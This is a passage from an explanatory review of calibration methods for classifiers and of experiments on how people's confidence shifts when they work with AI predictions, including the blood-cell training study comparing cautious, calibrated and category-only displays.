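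The developer again chooses the T with the lowest log-loss on held-out cases. Guo and colleagues show that temperature scaling then gives the most evenly spread probabilities for which the average logit of the true class equals the average expected under those probabilities. For example, the over-extreme judge from the previous section always had 90% confidence and was right 75% of the time. If the logit is 2.2 for the class the judge chooses and 0 for the other, the true class has an average logit of 0.75 × 2.2 = 1.65, but the average expected under the judge's stated probabilities is 0.90 × 2.2 = 1.98. The two averages are equal only when the confidence falls to 75%, which takes a temperature of 2.

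**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. It sorts the held-out cases by stated probability and uses each case's outcome (0 or 1) as its first estimate. Whenever an estimate is higher than the next one, it merges the neighbouring cases and gives them their average outcome. Suppose five cases with stated probabilities of 20%, 40%, 50%, 70% and 90% have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third outcomes are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, and the corrected probabilities are 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%.

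Isotonic regression can therefore fit curves that an LLO model cannot. But it needs far more data than temperature scaling, which estimates a single number. In the example, five cases are too few to justify a probability of 100%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that giving each class its own temperature also takes more validation data and risks overfitting.

### Which corrections keep the predicted class?

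Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest and so keeps the predicted class. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the order of the cases in a two-class task, but a nonzero intercept can move some of them across the 50% threshold. Isotonic regression can also move cases across the threshold. It never reverses the order of two cases, but it can give them the same probability.

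Recalibration sometimes helps by changing the predicted class. In the rare-event experiment, recalibrating the averages reduced misses because it raised them above 50% for many blasts that had been below it. Epping and colleagues even allowed negative slopes for individual annotators, since someone who regularly confuses the two types becomes informative once their answers are reversed.

For the network shown to novices, Hegeman and colleagues wanted to change certainty without changing accuracy, so they corrected only the slope. With two classes, this amounts to temperature scaling with a T below 1. The Brier score's reliability component fell from 0.036 to 0.005, which means the typical gap between predicted probability and observed frequency fell from about 19 percentage points to 7. The correction could not remove any tilt toward one class, so the network still classified 53.7% of the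 images as blasts, although only half of them were.

### When the data change

A correction is fitted to the relation between the classifier's probabilities and the outcomes in held-out cases, so it fails when that relation changes. In the earlier example of a laboratory where blasts are rarer, only the intercept becomes wrong, and temperature scaling can't correct this because it has no intercept to adjust.

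A change in the images can alter the slope too. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* tested classifiers on corrupted and unfamiliar images, where networks tend to become overconfident. Some underconfident models appeared to become better calibrated as the corruption got worse, because the shift toward overconfidence offset their initial underconfidence. After temperature scaling removed the initial differences in confidence, calibration error rose for all the models on such images.

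Suppose a network has 80% confidence in every answer on clear images and is right 90% of the time. On blurred images, its confidence falls to 75% and its accuracy to 78%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 3. Temperature scaling on the clear images would raise its confidence there to 90%, but the same temperature would raise its confidence on blurred images to about 85%, which is 7 points too high. Fitting a new temperature on blurred images would fix this, but that requires knowing the true classes of enough of them.

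## Do people take on the confidence of the AI they work with?

People who work with an AI for a while may begin to state probabilities like the AI's. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *As Confidence Aligns* with 270 online participants in the United States. They conclude that people's confidence in their own answers moves toward the AI's, that the shift persists once the AI is gone, and that it worsens calibration for most users. The experiment is good evidence of a shift, but weaker evidence that the AI's confidence caused the shift or that the shift worsened calibration.

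### Predicting incomes with and without an AI

Participants had to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight attributes, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours. They answered on a slider. The side they chose gave the prediction, and the distance from the middle gave their confidence, from 51% to 100%. After a tutorial, everyone went through three stages of 40 questions each:

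1. Participants answered alone.
2. They worked with the AI, always giving their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's.
3. They answered alone again.

Participants in the second stage stated their confidence before seeing the AI's, so any shift had to come from what they had seen on earlier questions.

The AI was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Li and colleagues chose the 40 second-stage questions so that the AI got 32 right, with an average confidence of 80.4%. Without the AI's help, participants were right about 64% of the time, and their accuracy did not change significantly between stages.

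The study had six groups of 45 people. In two groups, the AI was an adviser, and the participant made the final decision after seeing its answer. In two, it was an equal partner, and the more confident of the two answers counted. In the other two, it made the decisions and the participant only watched. For each role, one group learned after every question whether their answer was right, and the other did not.

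Li and colleagues measured alignment as the absolute difference between a participant's average confidence in a stage and the AI's confidence of 80.4%. For a participant who averaged 72%, the difference is 8.4 points. The table shows how much this difference shrank compared with the first stage, in standard deviations.

| Participants | While working with the AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
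| All | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Without feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| With feedback | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) |

The effects were small to moderate, and feedback weakened them. The AI's role made no detectable difference, and people who only watched the AI also moved closer to its confidence. The third stage took place in the same session, planned to last about 30 minutes, so the experiment shows only that the shift persists for some minutes.

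In the adviser groups, participants also stated their confidence in their final decision, after seeing the AI's answer. That confidence was 3.0 points away from the AI's average, compared with 7.9 points for their first answers. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a decision that follows an AI with 80% accuracy deserves more confidence than the participant's own first guess.

### When the shift worsens calibration

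Suppose a person is right 65% of the time, with an average confidence of 75%, and works with an AI whose accuracy and average confidence are both 90%. If the person's confidence moves a third of the way toward the AI's but their accuracy stays the same, their confidence rises to 80% and the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 10 points to 15. If the person states 80% for every answer, their Brier score is 0.25, the same as if they had stated 50% every time.

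The same movement can help other people. The table shows four people who each move a third of the way toward an average of 90%.

| Person | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, less confident than the AI | 65% | 75% | 80% | 10 | 15 |
| Overconfident, more confident than the AI | 65% | 96% | 94% | 31 | 29 |
| Underconfident, less confident than the AI | 75% | 60% | 70% | 15 | 5 |
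| Underconfident, more confident than the AI | 98% | 93% | 92% | 5 | 6 |

The underconfident person who starts at 60% benefits from becoming somewhat more confident, but at 90% they would be overconfident by 15 points, as large an error as they started with.

In the second stage of the experiment, 201 of the 270 participants (about three-quarters) were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to the AI's confidence would have made their calibration worse. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, 44 were underconfident and less confident than the AI, and none were underconfident and more confident than the AI.

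Li and colleagues tested this by correlating each participant's ECE with how far their confidence was from the AI's average confidence, controlling for accuracy. Among the 201, the correlation was −0.80, so those closer to the AI were worse calibrated. But the way Li and colleagues defined this group would almost automatically produce a negative correlation, even if nobody's confidence had moved. If two people are equally accurate, and both are overconfident but less confident than the AI, the one closer to the AI is more confident and so has a larger gap between confidence and accuracy.

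The paper does not report a direct test, which would compare each person's ECE before and after working with the AI. The part of the ECE that comes from chance would be similar in every stage, so it would mostly cancel out in that comparison. Li and colleagues also sorted participants by their confidence during or after the work with the AI, not by their initial confidence. The paper therefore does not show that calibration got worse for the 201 people.

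Their other evidence is that the correlation between participants' accuracy and their confidence fell from 0.17 in the first stage to 0.06 and 0.03 in the later ones. Each correlation has a standard error of about 0.06, so chance could explain much of the decline. The correlation also shows only whether more accurate participants were more confident, not whether anyone's confidence matched their accuracy.

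Harm is still plausible because most participants were overconfident and their accuracy did not improve, so a rise in confidence would have widened the gap between confidence and accuracy. The size of this effect is unknown.

### Did the AI's confidence cause the shift?

All participants worked with the same AI. The study had no comparison group that worked without an AI, saw the AI's answers but not its confidence, or worked with an AI that had a different average confidence. In the second stage, 245 of the 270 participants were less confident than the AI, so anything that raised people's confidence would have brought most of them closer to the AI's 80.4%. Practice or the mere presence of an AI could have had this effect.

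Li and colleagues argue against a general rise in confidence because some participants who had been more confident than the AI became less so. This is weak evidence, since a person's average confidence varies from stage to stage, and people with an unusually high average in one stage tend to have a lower one in the next. The researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms may have raised confidence and that their design cannot separate them.

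Showing that people's confidence tracks an AI's requires testing at least two levels of AI confidence, and this experiment tested only one. Later papers have sometimes claimed more than it showed. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes participants' confidence as tracking the level the AI expressed, and cites the experiment as part of the proof that confidence transfer is a "robust mechanism".

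### Confidence matching between people

Psychologists had already found a similar effect in pairs of people, which they call confidence matching. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design. Two people answer separately and see each other's answers and confidence, and then the computer adopts the more confident answer. Over many rounds, their average confidence becomes more similar. Matching helps if the two are about equally skilled, because without it the person who habitually states higher confidence would make most of the decisions. If their skills differ, matching is less useful because it hides who is more likely to be right.

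People can match each other's confidence even when they don't make a joint decision. Pescetelli and Yeung (2022), in *Benefits of spontaneous confidence alignment between dyad members*, found that partners' average confidence moved closer together when they could see each other's responses but still answered individually. Blanchard and colleagues found confidence matching in 105 pairs who answered general-knowledge questions, both when partners only saw each other's ratings and when they talked. Matching predicted gains in accuracy only when partners could not talk.

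According to Blanchard and colleagues, the less confident partner in a pair typically gains more confidence than the other loses, so the pair's average confidence rises. In *Confidence over competence* (Schneider, Calapai and colleagues, 2025), people used a joystick to follow the direction of moving dots, tilting it further the more confident they were. Each person could see a partner's responses, but the two earned their rewards separately. Most people were more confident with a partner than alone, but average accuracy did not improve. If people respond to an AI in the same way, a very confident AI will raise their confidence more than a cautious one lowers it.

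### Four possible mechanisms

Several mechanisms could make a person's confidence resemble an AI's, and they lead to different predictions:

- Anchoring on a number. A number that people have just seen pulls the next number they give toward it, whether or not it is relevant. The shift should follow the AI's most recent outputs, and an unrelated percentage on the screen should have a similar effect.
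- Copying how the AI uses the scale. People learn from the AI which numbers go with being fairly sure or very sure. Their stated confidence changes but their private confidence does not, so they should bet on their answers and double-check them as often as before.
- Inferring that the task is easy. If the AI is confident, the questions may be easier than they seemed. Private confidence should then change too, and the effect should weaken when feedback tells people how well they are doing.
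- Feeling more competent. Having an AI to work with, or finding that it agrees, makes people surer of themselves. Their confidence should rise whatever probabilities the AI displays, even low ones.

The effect of feedback in the income experiment fits both the inference about difficulty and the feeling of competence equally well, because feedback would correct either. Simple anchoring does not as easily explain why the shift lasted through 40 questions without the AI, unless people also anchor on their own earlier answers.

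Friedemann, Bang and Yeung (2025), in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, tried to separate private confidence from stated confidence. In two experiments with 29 and 59 participants, people made quick visual judgments, such as which of two boxes contained more dots. They worked with two computer-generated partners, presented as past participants of similar skill. Both partners were right about 80% of the time, but one's confidence averaged about 67% and the other's about 92%.

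Participants were equally accurate with both partners, but their confidence was 4.5 to 7.5 points higher with the confident one, or 18% to 30% of the 25-point difference in confidence between the partners. Since the partners were equally accurate, the difference in the partners' confidence must have caused the shift. But Friedemann and colleagues didn't compare either partner with working alone, so the shift could come mostly from the confident partner raising people's confidence rather than the cautious one lowering it. Some participants stayed very confident even with the cautious partner.

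On a third of the trials, participants could look at an easier version of the picture before settling on an answer. People who privately feel less sure should do this more often. In a version of the task with no feedback and no joint decision, participants tended to look again more often when their partner was cautious, as the inference about difficulty predicts, but the evidence was weak in both experiments (p = 0.09 and 0.10).

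In the other version, participants received feedback on every trial, and the more confident answer counted for both partners. At the same stated confidence, participants looked again less often with the cautious partner than with the confident one, which suggests that their stated confidence had changed more than their private confidence. They had a good reason to adjust what they stated, because someone who states 75% alongside a partner who usually states 92% will almost never affect the joint decision. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people change the confidence they report than that they change the confidence they feel.

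By contrast, *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* suggests that people do more than imitate their partner's stated confidence. It also used computer-generated partners, feedback and a rule that favoured the more confident answer. With a confident partner, participants answered faster and with more confidence but were no more accurate. With a cautious partner, their pupils were larger between trials, which can be a sign of uncertainty and would not be expected from imitation alone. However, pupils also respond to effort, surprise and arousal, and the two samples had only 12 and 15 people. Participants' confidence also depended on the confidence their partner had stated on the previous trial, as anchoring would predict.

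In both sets of experiments, participants thought their partner was human. If people know an AI is much more accurate than they are, they have less reason to infer from its confidence that a task is easy, because a question can be easy for the AI and hard for them. Copying how the AI uses the scale doesn't depend on similar skill in this way.

Studies give mixed support to the idea that people simply feel more competent when an AI helps them. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people who classified news were more confident with an AI's help, whether or not its answers matched the reference labels. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), average confidence hardly changed when participants saw the AI's prediction (3.66 before and 3.61 after). It rose to 3.81 only when they also saw an explanation, which did not make them more accurate. An AI's answer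 alone may therefore not be enough to make people feel more competent.

Whether the AI agrees with people may matter more. *What's the Difference?* (2026) found that people who used an AI for self-diagnosis became more confident when it agreed with them but hardly less confident when it disagreed. Over a whole session, this could raise people's confidence regardless of the percentages the AI showed. In the adviser groups of the income experiment, participants' first answers matched the AI's in at least 69% of cases. However, these three studies measured confidence in decisions that people made with the AI's help, and any increase may not carry over to judgments they make alone.

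### Separating the AI's confidence from its accuracy

Comparing well-calibrated AIs would not show which mechanism changes people's confidence, because the more confident AI would also be more accurate. Suppose one group works with an AI whose accuracy and average confidence are both 90%, and another with an AI for which both are 70%. If the first group ends up more confident, its members may have taken on the AI's confidence, or they may be more confident because the AI's answers matched theirs more often. Someone who is right 65% of the time on two-choice questions, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, would give the same answer as the first AI on 62% of questions and the second on 56%. With feedback, the first group would also see that its AI was right more often and might conclude that the task is easy.

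An AI with 80% accuracy and 80% confidence poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Participants whose confidence moves toward 80% may be responding to the displayed probabilities or to how often the AI turns out to be right.

A study can keep the AI's accuracy the same for everyone and vary only its confidence by giving different groups different probabilities for the same predictions, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* did. A group that sees the predictions without probabilities shows how much of the change in confidence comes from working with an AI at all. It also helps to show one group probabilities that are lower than the participants' own confidence. If participants are matching the AI, their confidence should fall, whereas practice or a feeling of competence would raise it.

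## What do people learn from a calibrated display and from a cautious one?

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* tested this with 300 novices, who all worked with the same network but saw its predictions in one of three forms. Those who saw its original, overly cautious probabilities were better calibrated afterward. The calibration of those who saw recalibrated probabilities neither improved nor measurably worsened.

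### Why calibration is hard to teach

The simplest way to train people is to tell them after each answer whether they were right, which psychologists call outcome feedback. A single outcome is little evidence about a probability, so to check an answer of 80%, people would have to remember how all their other 80% answers turned out.

A single score can mislead a learner even when it comes from a proper scoring rule. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 70%, but the learner answers 90%. On average, 90% gets a worse Brier score than 70% would (0.25 against 0.21, where lower is better), but it gets a better score whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time.

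*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) tested both kinds of feedback in experiments with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose which of two urban areas had the larger population and stated their confidence. One group learned after each question whether their answers were right. Another group also saw a score based on a modified logarithmic rule, and learned after each block whether they were overconfident or underconfident overall. Neither group's calibration improved compared with a group that received no feedback.

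Training has worked better when people receive an explanation of how well calibrated they were over many answers. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), *Training for calibration*, participants completed 11 sessions of 200 questions. After each session, the researchers spent five to ten minutes discussing the participant's calibration graph and scores. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first discussion. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. Koriat and colleagues took the sudden improvement to mean that people had learned to make simple adjustments to the probabilities they reported.

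Benson and Önkal found a similar jump in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (1992). Their participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Feedback about calibration helped, but all of the improvement came between the second and third sessions. Simple outcome feedback had very little effect.

A general adjustment of this kind doesn't help people tell one case from another. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) compared two kinds of training on questions about art history. Telling participants how well calibrated they had been reduced their overconfidence but did not improve their discrimination. Participants who were taught about the art improved their discrimination but became more overconfident. Stone and Opel concluded that the two skills need separate training.

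The evidence on whether outcome feedback and proper scoring rules improve calibration is more mixed than Hegeman and colleagues suggest when they state flatly that neither does. Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, asked 443 people whether a grid contained more Xs or more Os. Among people who received outcome feedback, those who were better at the task tended to be more confident (a correlation of 0.27), while the correlation without feedback was 0.006. Participants rated their confidence only from 1 to 4, so the experiment could not show whether anyone's confidence matched their accuracy. The benefit disappeared in a second, very similar task with coloured circles.

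Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, had more success with a scoring rule. Over eight sessions, 29 people received points based on their Brier score after every 27 trials, while 32 others received points for performance on the task itself. The first group's Brier scores improved more, even on a memory task they had not practised. Averaging over 27 trials may have made the score a clearer signal. But the rule treated the lowest of four confidence ratings as a 0% chance of being right, although even a guess is right half the time. Participants could therefore have improved their scores just by avoiding the low ratings. Carpenter and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to a change in overall confidence and partly to confidence that better separated right answers from wrong ones.

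In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice report that less than 30 minutes of training modestly reduced overconfidence among 153 business students who forecast football results. They describe the study as exploratory.

An AI's probabilities could be an easier way to teach calibration, because a classifier produces one for every case without an instructor. They also give information that outcome feedback lacks. A learner who sees "65% probability of being a Blast" rather than just "Blast" learns that a capable classifier could not identify the cell with confidence.

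### How the experiment worked

Hegeman and colleagues recruited 327 people in the United States through an online labour market and excluded 27 who failed simple attention checks. That left 100 in each of three groups. Participants first studied 40 labelled cells, half of them blasts, and then stated the probability of blast for new cells in three phases:

1. Training: 100 cells. After each answer, participants saw the cell's true type.
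2. Practice: 100 cells. After each answer, they saw the network's prediction instead of the true type.
3. Test: 180 cells. They saw neither.

Only 120 of the test answers counted toward the results. The other 60 were for cells that participants had already judged, either in the earlier phases or earlier in the test.

The groups differed only in the display they saw during practice:

- The cautious group saw the network's original probabilities, which had a reliability of 0.036.
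- The calibrated group saw the recalibrated probabilities, which had a reliability of 0.005 and were mostly near 0% or 100%.
- The category group saw only "Blast" or "Non-Blast".

The predicted class was the same in all three displays, so the network was about 94% accurate for everyone. The researchers told participants this figure and said that half of the cells in each phase were blasts. They also suggested that participants could use the predictions to improve their own probability judgments.

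Everyone received $3 and could win another $4, with a chance equal to 1 minus their Brier score in the test. During training and practice, participants also saw what their chance would have been after every 50 cells. All three groups received both outcome feedback and feedback from a scoring rule, so any difference between the groups must come from something else.

The bonus was a fairly weak incentive, because someone who answered 50% every time would have had a 75% chance of winning it. The novices' average reliability and resolution during training imply Brier scores of about 0.25 to 0.27, so their answers gave them no better chance than a constant 50% would have. They could classify about 70% of the cells correctly, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

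### Which groups became better calibrated?

The table compares each group's answers during training with its answers in the final test. The slope is the linear-in-log-odds (LLO) slope. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the answers are too extreme.

| Measure | Group | Training | Test | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Cautious | 0.206 | 0.159 | −0.046 (−0.063 to −0.030) |
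| | Calibrated | 0.208 | 0.216 | +0.007 (−0.010 to 0.024) |
| | Category | 0.214 | 0.215 | +0.001 (−0.015 to 0.018) |
| Reliability | Cautious | 0.063 | 0.041 | −0.020 (−0.030 to −0.011) |
| | Calibrated | 0.062 | 0.068 | +0.005 (−0.004 to 0.014) |
| | Category | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.000 (−0.009 to 0.009) |
| LLO slope | Cautious | 0.291 | 0.547 | +0.260 (0.195 to 0.327) |
| | Calibrated | 0.275 | 0.276 | +0.002 (−0.030 to 0.034) |
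| | Category | 0.285 | 0.333 | +0.045 (0.011 to 0.085) |

Each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true change, given the data and the statistical model. Hegeman and colleagues call a change credible if its interval excludes zero. They estimated each change separately, so some estimates differ slightly from the gap between the two columns.

ECE fell by about a fifth in the cautious group and hardly changed in the other two. It fell by 0.048 more in the cautious group than in the category group (0.025 to 0.072), and by 0.055 more than in the calibrated group (0.030 to 0.077). These comparisons are the strongest evidence in the experiment, because practice and repeated scoring affected all three groups alike.

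The calibrated group's ECE rose by 0.007 (interval −0.010 to 0.024). The data rule out a large deterioration but are compatible with a small one, no change or a slight improvement. The comparison with the category group is also inconclusive, with a difference in ECE of 0.006 (−0.017 to 0.029). Novices were about as badly calibrated after seeing the calibrated display as they were before.

The slopes weakly suggest that the calibrated display had a disadvantage. The category group's slope rose slightly and the calibrated group's did not, but the interval for the difference of 0.044 just includes zero (−0.002 to 0.096). If the difference is real, seeing very certain probabilities prevented a small improvement that people made when they saw only categories, but this would not mean that the probabilities made anyone more over-extreme.

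The cautious group's answers were still much too extreme, as its slope of 0.547 shows. Hegeman and colleagues note that the group's final reliability of 0.041 approached the cautious display's own 0.036, but the two erred in opposite directions, since the display's probabilities were too close to 50% and the participants' answers were too far from it.

The participants also varied in how much they improved. In the cautious group, individual changes in slope had a standard deviation of about 0.26, as large as the average change. If these changes follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, about one participant in six did not improve. In the other groups, the standard deviation was only about 0.1, so few people could have changed much in either direction.

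The LLO intercept, which measures a tilt toward one class, moved close to zero in every group. It changed most in the cautious group, from 0.126 to −0.034, but that group also started furthest from zero. The tilt was small even at the start, so it contributed little to the differences in ECE.

### Did the cautious group become more accurate?

All three groups classified more cells correctly in the test than in training, by similar amounts. Resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures discrimination, can range from 0 to 0.25 in this experiment.

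| Measure | Group | Training | Test | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Cautious | 70.3% | 73.9% | +3.8 points (1.6 to 5.8) |
| | Calibrated | 69.2% | 72.2% | +3.0 points (1.0 to 4.9) |
| | Category | 67.3% | 69.9% | +2.6 points (0.5 to 4.4) |
| Resolution | Cautious | 0.058 | 0.068 | +0.010 (0.004 to 0.017) |
| | Calibrated | 0.059 | 0.061 | +0.002 (−0.004 to 0.008) |
| | Category | 0.047 | 0.052 | +0.005 (−0.002 to 0.011) |

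The groups' accuracy gains did not differ credibly. The cautious group gained 0.7 points more than the calibrated group, with an interval from −2.0 to 3.4.

The result for resolution is less clear. Resolution rose credibly only in the cautious group, but the gain was not credibly larger than in the calibrated group (0.008, −0.001 to 0.017) or the category group (0.006, −0.003 to 0.014). The cautious display may have taught people to tell the cells apart slightly better, but part of the gain could be an artefact. Stone and Opel point out that people who use more of the scale can get a higher discrimination score without becoming more skilled, and the cautious group used the middle of the scale more in the test.

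The cautious group's Brier score, which combines reliability and resolution, fell from about 0.255 to 0.223, and roughly two-thirds of the improvement came from calibration. The other groups' scores stayed above 0.25, so their answers in the test were still no better than always answering 50%.

### Less certainty overall, or better judgment about each cell?

People can become less over-extreme by using the same rule to lower their certainty for every cell, or by learning which cells are doubtful and lowering it only for those. Measuring accuracy may not distinguish between the two.

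A novice might correctly classify 90% of the easy half of a set of cells and 50% of the hard half, which is 70% overall. If the novice at first answers 95% or 5% for every cell, those answers are much too certain. The novice could become calibrated by answering 70% or 30% for every cell, or by answering 90% or 10% for the easy cells and 50% for the hard ones. Accuracy is 70% either way if the novice guesses on the cells rated 50%, but the second approach requires having learned to recognize hard cells.

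Recalibration shows the difference between the two novices. Recalibrating the original answers turns 95% into 70% and 5% into 30%, which matches the answers of the novice who lowered every probability. The answers of the novice who learned about individual cells are more spread out, at 10%, 50% and 90%.

That wider set is called a mean-preserving spread of the narrower one. Half of the cells at 70% have moved to 90% and half to 50%, so their average is still 70%. The cells at 30% have likewise split between 10% and 50%, which leaves the overall average unchanged. Cells that used to have the same probability can now have different ones.

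In 1951, the statistician David Blackwell showed that if both sets of probabilities are calibrated, the wider one is at least as useful for every possible decision. Statisticians call the wider set Blackwell more informative. For example, under the rule from the first section, a doctor intervenes when the probability p is above a cutoff t, and gains p − t on average for each such cell.

| Cutoff | Average gain with 30% and 70% | Average gain with 10%, 50% and 90% |
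|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.300 | 0.325 |
| 50% | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 80% | 0.000 | 0.025 |

With a cutoff of 80%, the doctor who sees only 30% and 70% never intervenes, while the second doctor can act on the quarter of cells at 90%. With a cutoff of 20%, the extra information lets the second doctor leave the cells at 10% alone. At 50%, the two sets of probabilities lead to equally good decisions, which is why the accuracy is the same.

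### Why resolution does not settle the question

Resolution also measures the spread of recalibrated probabilities, but it reduces the whole distribution to one number, its variance. Hegeman and colleagues give an example of two perfectly calibrated systems with the same resolution:

- System A assigns 0% to one-sixth of the cells, 50% to two-thirds and 100% to the remaining sixth.
- System B assigns about 21% to half of the cells and about 79% to the other half.

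A and B both have a resolution of 1/12, or 0.083. At a cutoff of 25%, A is more valuable, with an average gain of 0.292 compared with 0.269 for B. The doctor using A intervenes on all cells except the sixth that are certainly not blasts. The doctor using B leaves half of the cells alone, but gains little by doing so because their 21% probability of being blasts is close to the cutoff.

With a cutoff of 50%, B is more valuable, at 0.144 against 0.083. A now offers no guidance on two-thirds of the cells, whereas B's probabilities are on the correct side of 50% more often than not for all of them. At 75%, A is better again, at 0.042 against 0.019, because it identifies some cells that are certain to be blasts. A is therefore better near both ends and B in the middle, so the paper isn't quite right to say that one system is better for low cutoffs and the other for high ones. It also follows that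 neither is a mean-preserving spread of the other.

### What the spread of the novices' answers shows

Hegeman and colleagues applied this comparison to their participants. They fitted an LLO curve to each person's answers in each phase and replaced every answer with the frequency of blasts that the curve gave for it. They then pooled the results for each group and plotted the cumulative area under the distribution. When two distributions have the same mean, the one whose curve is never lower is a mean-preserving spread of the other. The higher the curve is at a doctor's cutoff, the more that doctor gains.

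In all three groups, the test answers were a mean-preserving spread of the training answers, but only barely, with no obvious difference between the groups. This slight widening fits the groups' similar gains in accuracy. If people had learned from the probabilities which cells were doubtful, the spread should have grown more in the cautious and calibrated groups than in the category group, which saw no probabilities. The network's own recalibrated probabilities were far more spread out than any group's answers.

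A general reduction in certainty therefore explains most of the cautious group's improvement. If it explains all of the improvement, the rise in slope from 0.291 to 0.547 is equivalent to everyone multiplying their log-odds by about 0.53, which would turn an answer of 99% into 92% and 90% into 76%. Less random variation in people's answers would also have raised the slope, but it would have widened the spread of the recalibrated answers, which hardly increased.

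This analysis has weaknesses, some of which the paper acknowledges. The researchers did not preregister it, and they judged the curves by eye, without intervals or a statistical test. They could have missed a small amount of learning about individual cells, which the estimates of resolution do not rule out. Pooling everyone's answers may also hide learning by some people if others became less discriminating. Recalibration with an LLO curve exactly reverses a general adjustment only if that adjustment has the same shape. For example, someone who stopped answering above 90% would merge answers that used to be distinct, and no recalibration could separate them.

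Under other conditions, AI predictions can teach people to distinguish cases. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, ran field experiments in which medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. Novices who saw an AI's probabilities during training, without explanations, later classified 82% of cases correctly on their own, 5 percentage points more than novices who had trained without the AI. Another group used the AI, including its explanatory features, for the first 15 of 30 practice cases and diagnosed the rest without it. On those remaining cases, they were 10 percentage points more accurate than the control group.

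These results are compatible with the blood-cell experiment because the two studies made different comparisons. He and colleagues compared people who saw AI predictions with people who saw none, and they measured accuracy rather than calibration. Everyone in the blood-cell experiment saw accurate predictions. The predicted classes may have taught all three groups something about the cells, but no group practised without the network, so the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of practice.

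### Do people copy the AI's probabilities?

One explanation for the results is that people mirror the probabilities they see, becoming more cautious after cautious displays and more certain after very certain ones. The cautious group's answers fit this explanation. During training, almost half of them were at most 10% or at least 90%. In the test, that share fell below 40%, which brought the group's answers closer to the display's. The drop looks modest next to the near-doubling of the slope, but it leaves out changes within those ranges. For example, someone who moves from 99% to 92% is much less over-extreme but is still counted as answering at least 90%.

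Even the cautious group did not reproduce the full distribution of probabilities it was shown. Its most common answers were still the two ends of the scale, and there is no evidence that it learned which cells the network classified with low confidence. Hegeman and colleagues conclude that a general level of certainty transferred from the network to the participants. They consider this consistent with the study by Li, Yang and colleagues, in which people's confidence moved toward an AI's average confidence.

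The explanation does not fit the calibrated group. Its display was in the extreme ranges for more than 80% of the images, but fewer than half of the participants' own answers were, so they had plenty of room to become more extreme. If they had moved even a quarter of the way toward the display, more than 55% of their answers would have been extreme. Instead, the distribution of their answers and their slope stayed essentially the same.

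The display did not correct novices' over-extremity, but it did not increase it either, although the paper's introduction raises the possibility that a very certain AI would reinforce it. If certainty transfers from an AI to people, it did so in only one direction in this experiment.

Hegeman and colleagues suggest that the calibrated display "offered no corrective example" to people who were already too certain. This explains why the calibrated group did not improve, but not why it did not get worse. One possible reason is that participants knew the network was much more accurate than they were, so its certainty gave them little reason to be certain themselves. They had also just seen the true type of 100 cells and learned how often they were wrong. The instructions warned them that confident mistakes would sharply reduce their chance of a bonus. Any of these could have kept them from becoming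 more certain, but the experiment did not test these explanations.

The calibrated display may also have worked much like outcome feedback. When a network is right 94% of the time and usually gives a probability near 0% or 100%, showing people that probability is in effect showing them the answer. The category display also did this, without a number. The two groups' similar results fit this interpretation, as does the weak record of outcome feedback in earlier research.

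### Which feature of the cautious display helped?

The cautious display's probabilities were less certain on average than the calibrated display's. They were also closer to the certainty that a person with 70% accuracy can justify, and more varied instead of clustering at the ends of the scale. Because the displays differed in all these ways at once, the experiment cannot show which of the differences mattered.

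The explanations predict different results for underconfident people. If caution alone helps, the same display should also lower their certainty, which would worsen their calibration. If closeness to the learner's ability matters instead, they should benefit from a display that is somewhat more certain than they are. The paper concludes that the benefit comes from the match between display and learner. But it tested only over-extreme novices and two levels of certainty, and for these novices the more cautious display was also the better match.

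Varied probabilities could help by showing people that answers in the middle of the scale are reasonable. They could also help people learn which features of a cell are associated with uncertainty, but the spread analysis found no sign of that. A display that gave 80% for every predicted blast and 20% for every predicted non-blast would be cautious without being varied. If people improved as much with that display as with the original probabilities, variety would not be necessary for the improvement.

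The result may also not extend to other settings, because the experiment used one visual task, one network with a single level of accuracy, and only novice participants. A cautious display might harm experts, whose accuracy justifies more certainty. The researchers based their sample size on a similar earlier experiment with 100 people per group, in which the form of the AI's predictions also had credible effects. This is some evidence that the result is not a fluke, although the preprint gives no figures from the earlier experiment.

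Participants took the final test straight after practising with the network, in a session with a median length of 48 minutes. A general reduction in certainty may fade as people forget the display. It may also fail to carry over to other kinds of judgment, since some of the improvement from Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's much longer training did not carry over. If it does, it could make people too cautious on easier tasks.

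## Do calibrated probabilities lead people to better decisions while the AI is present?

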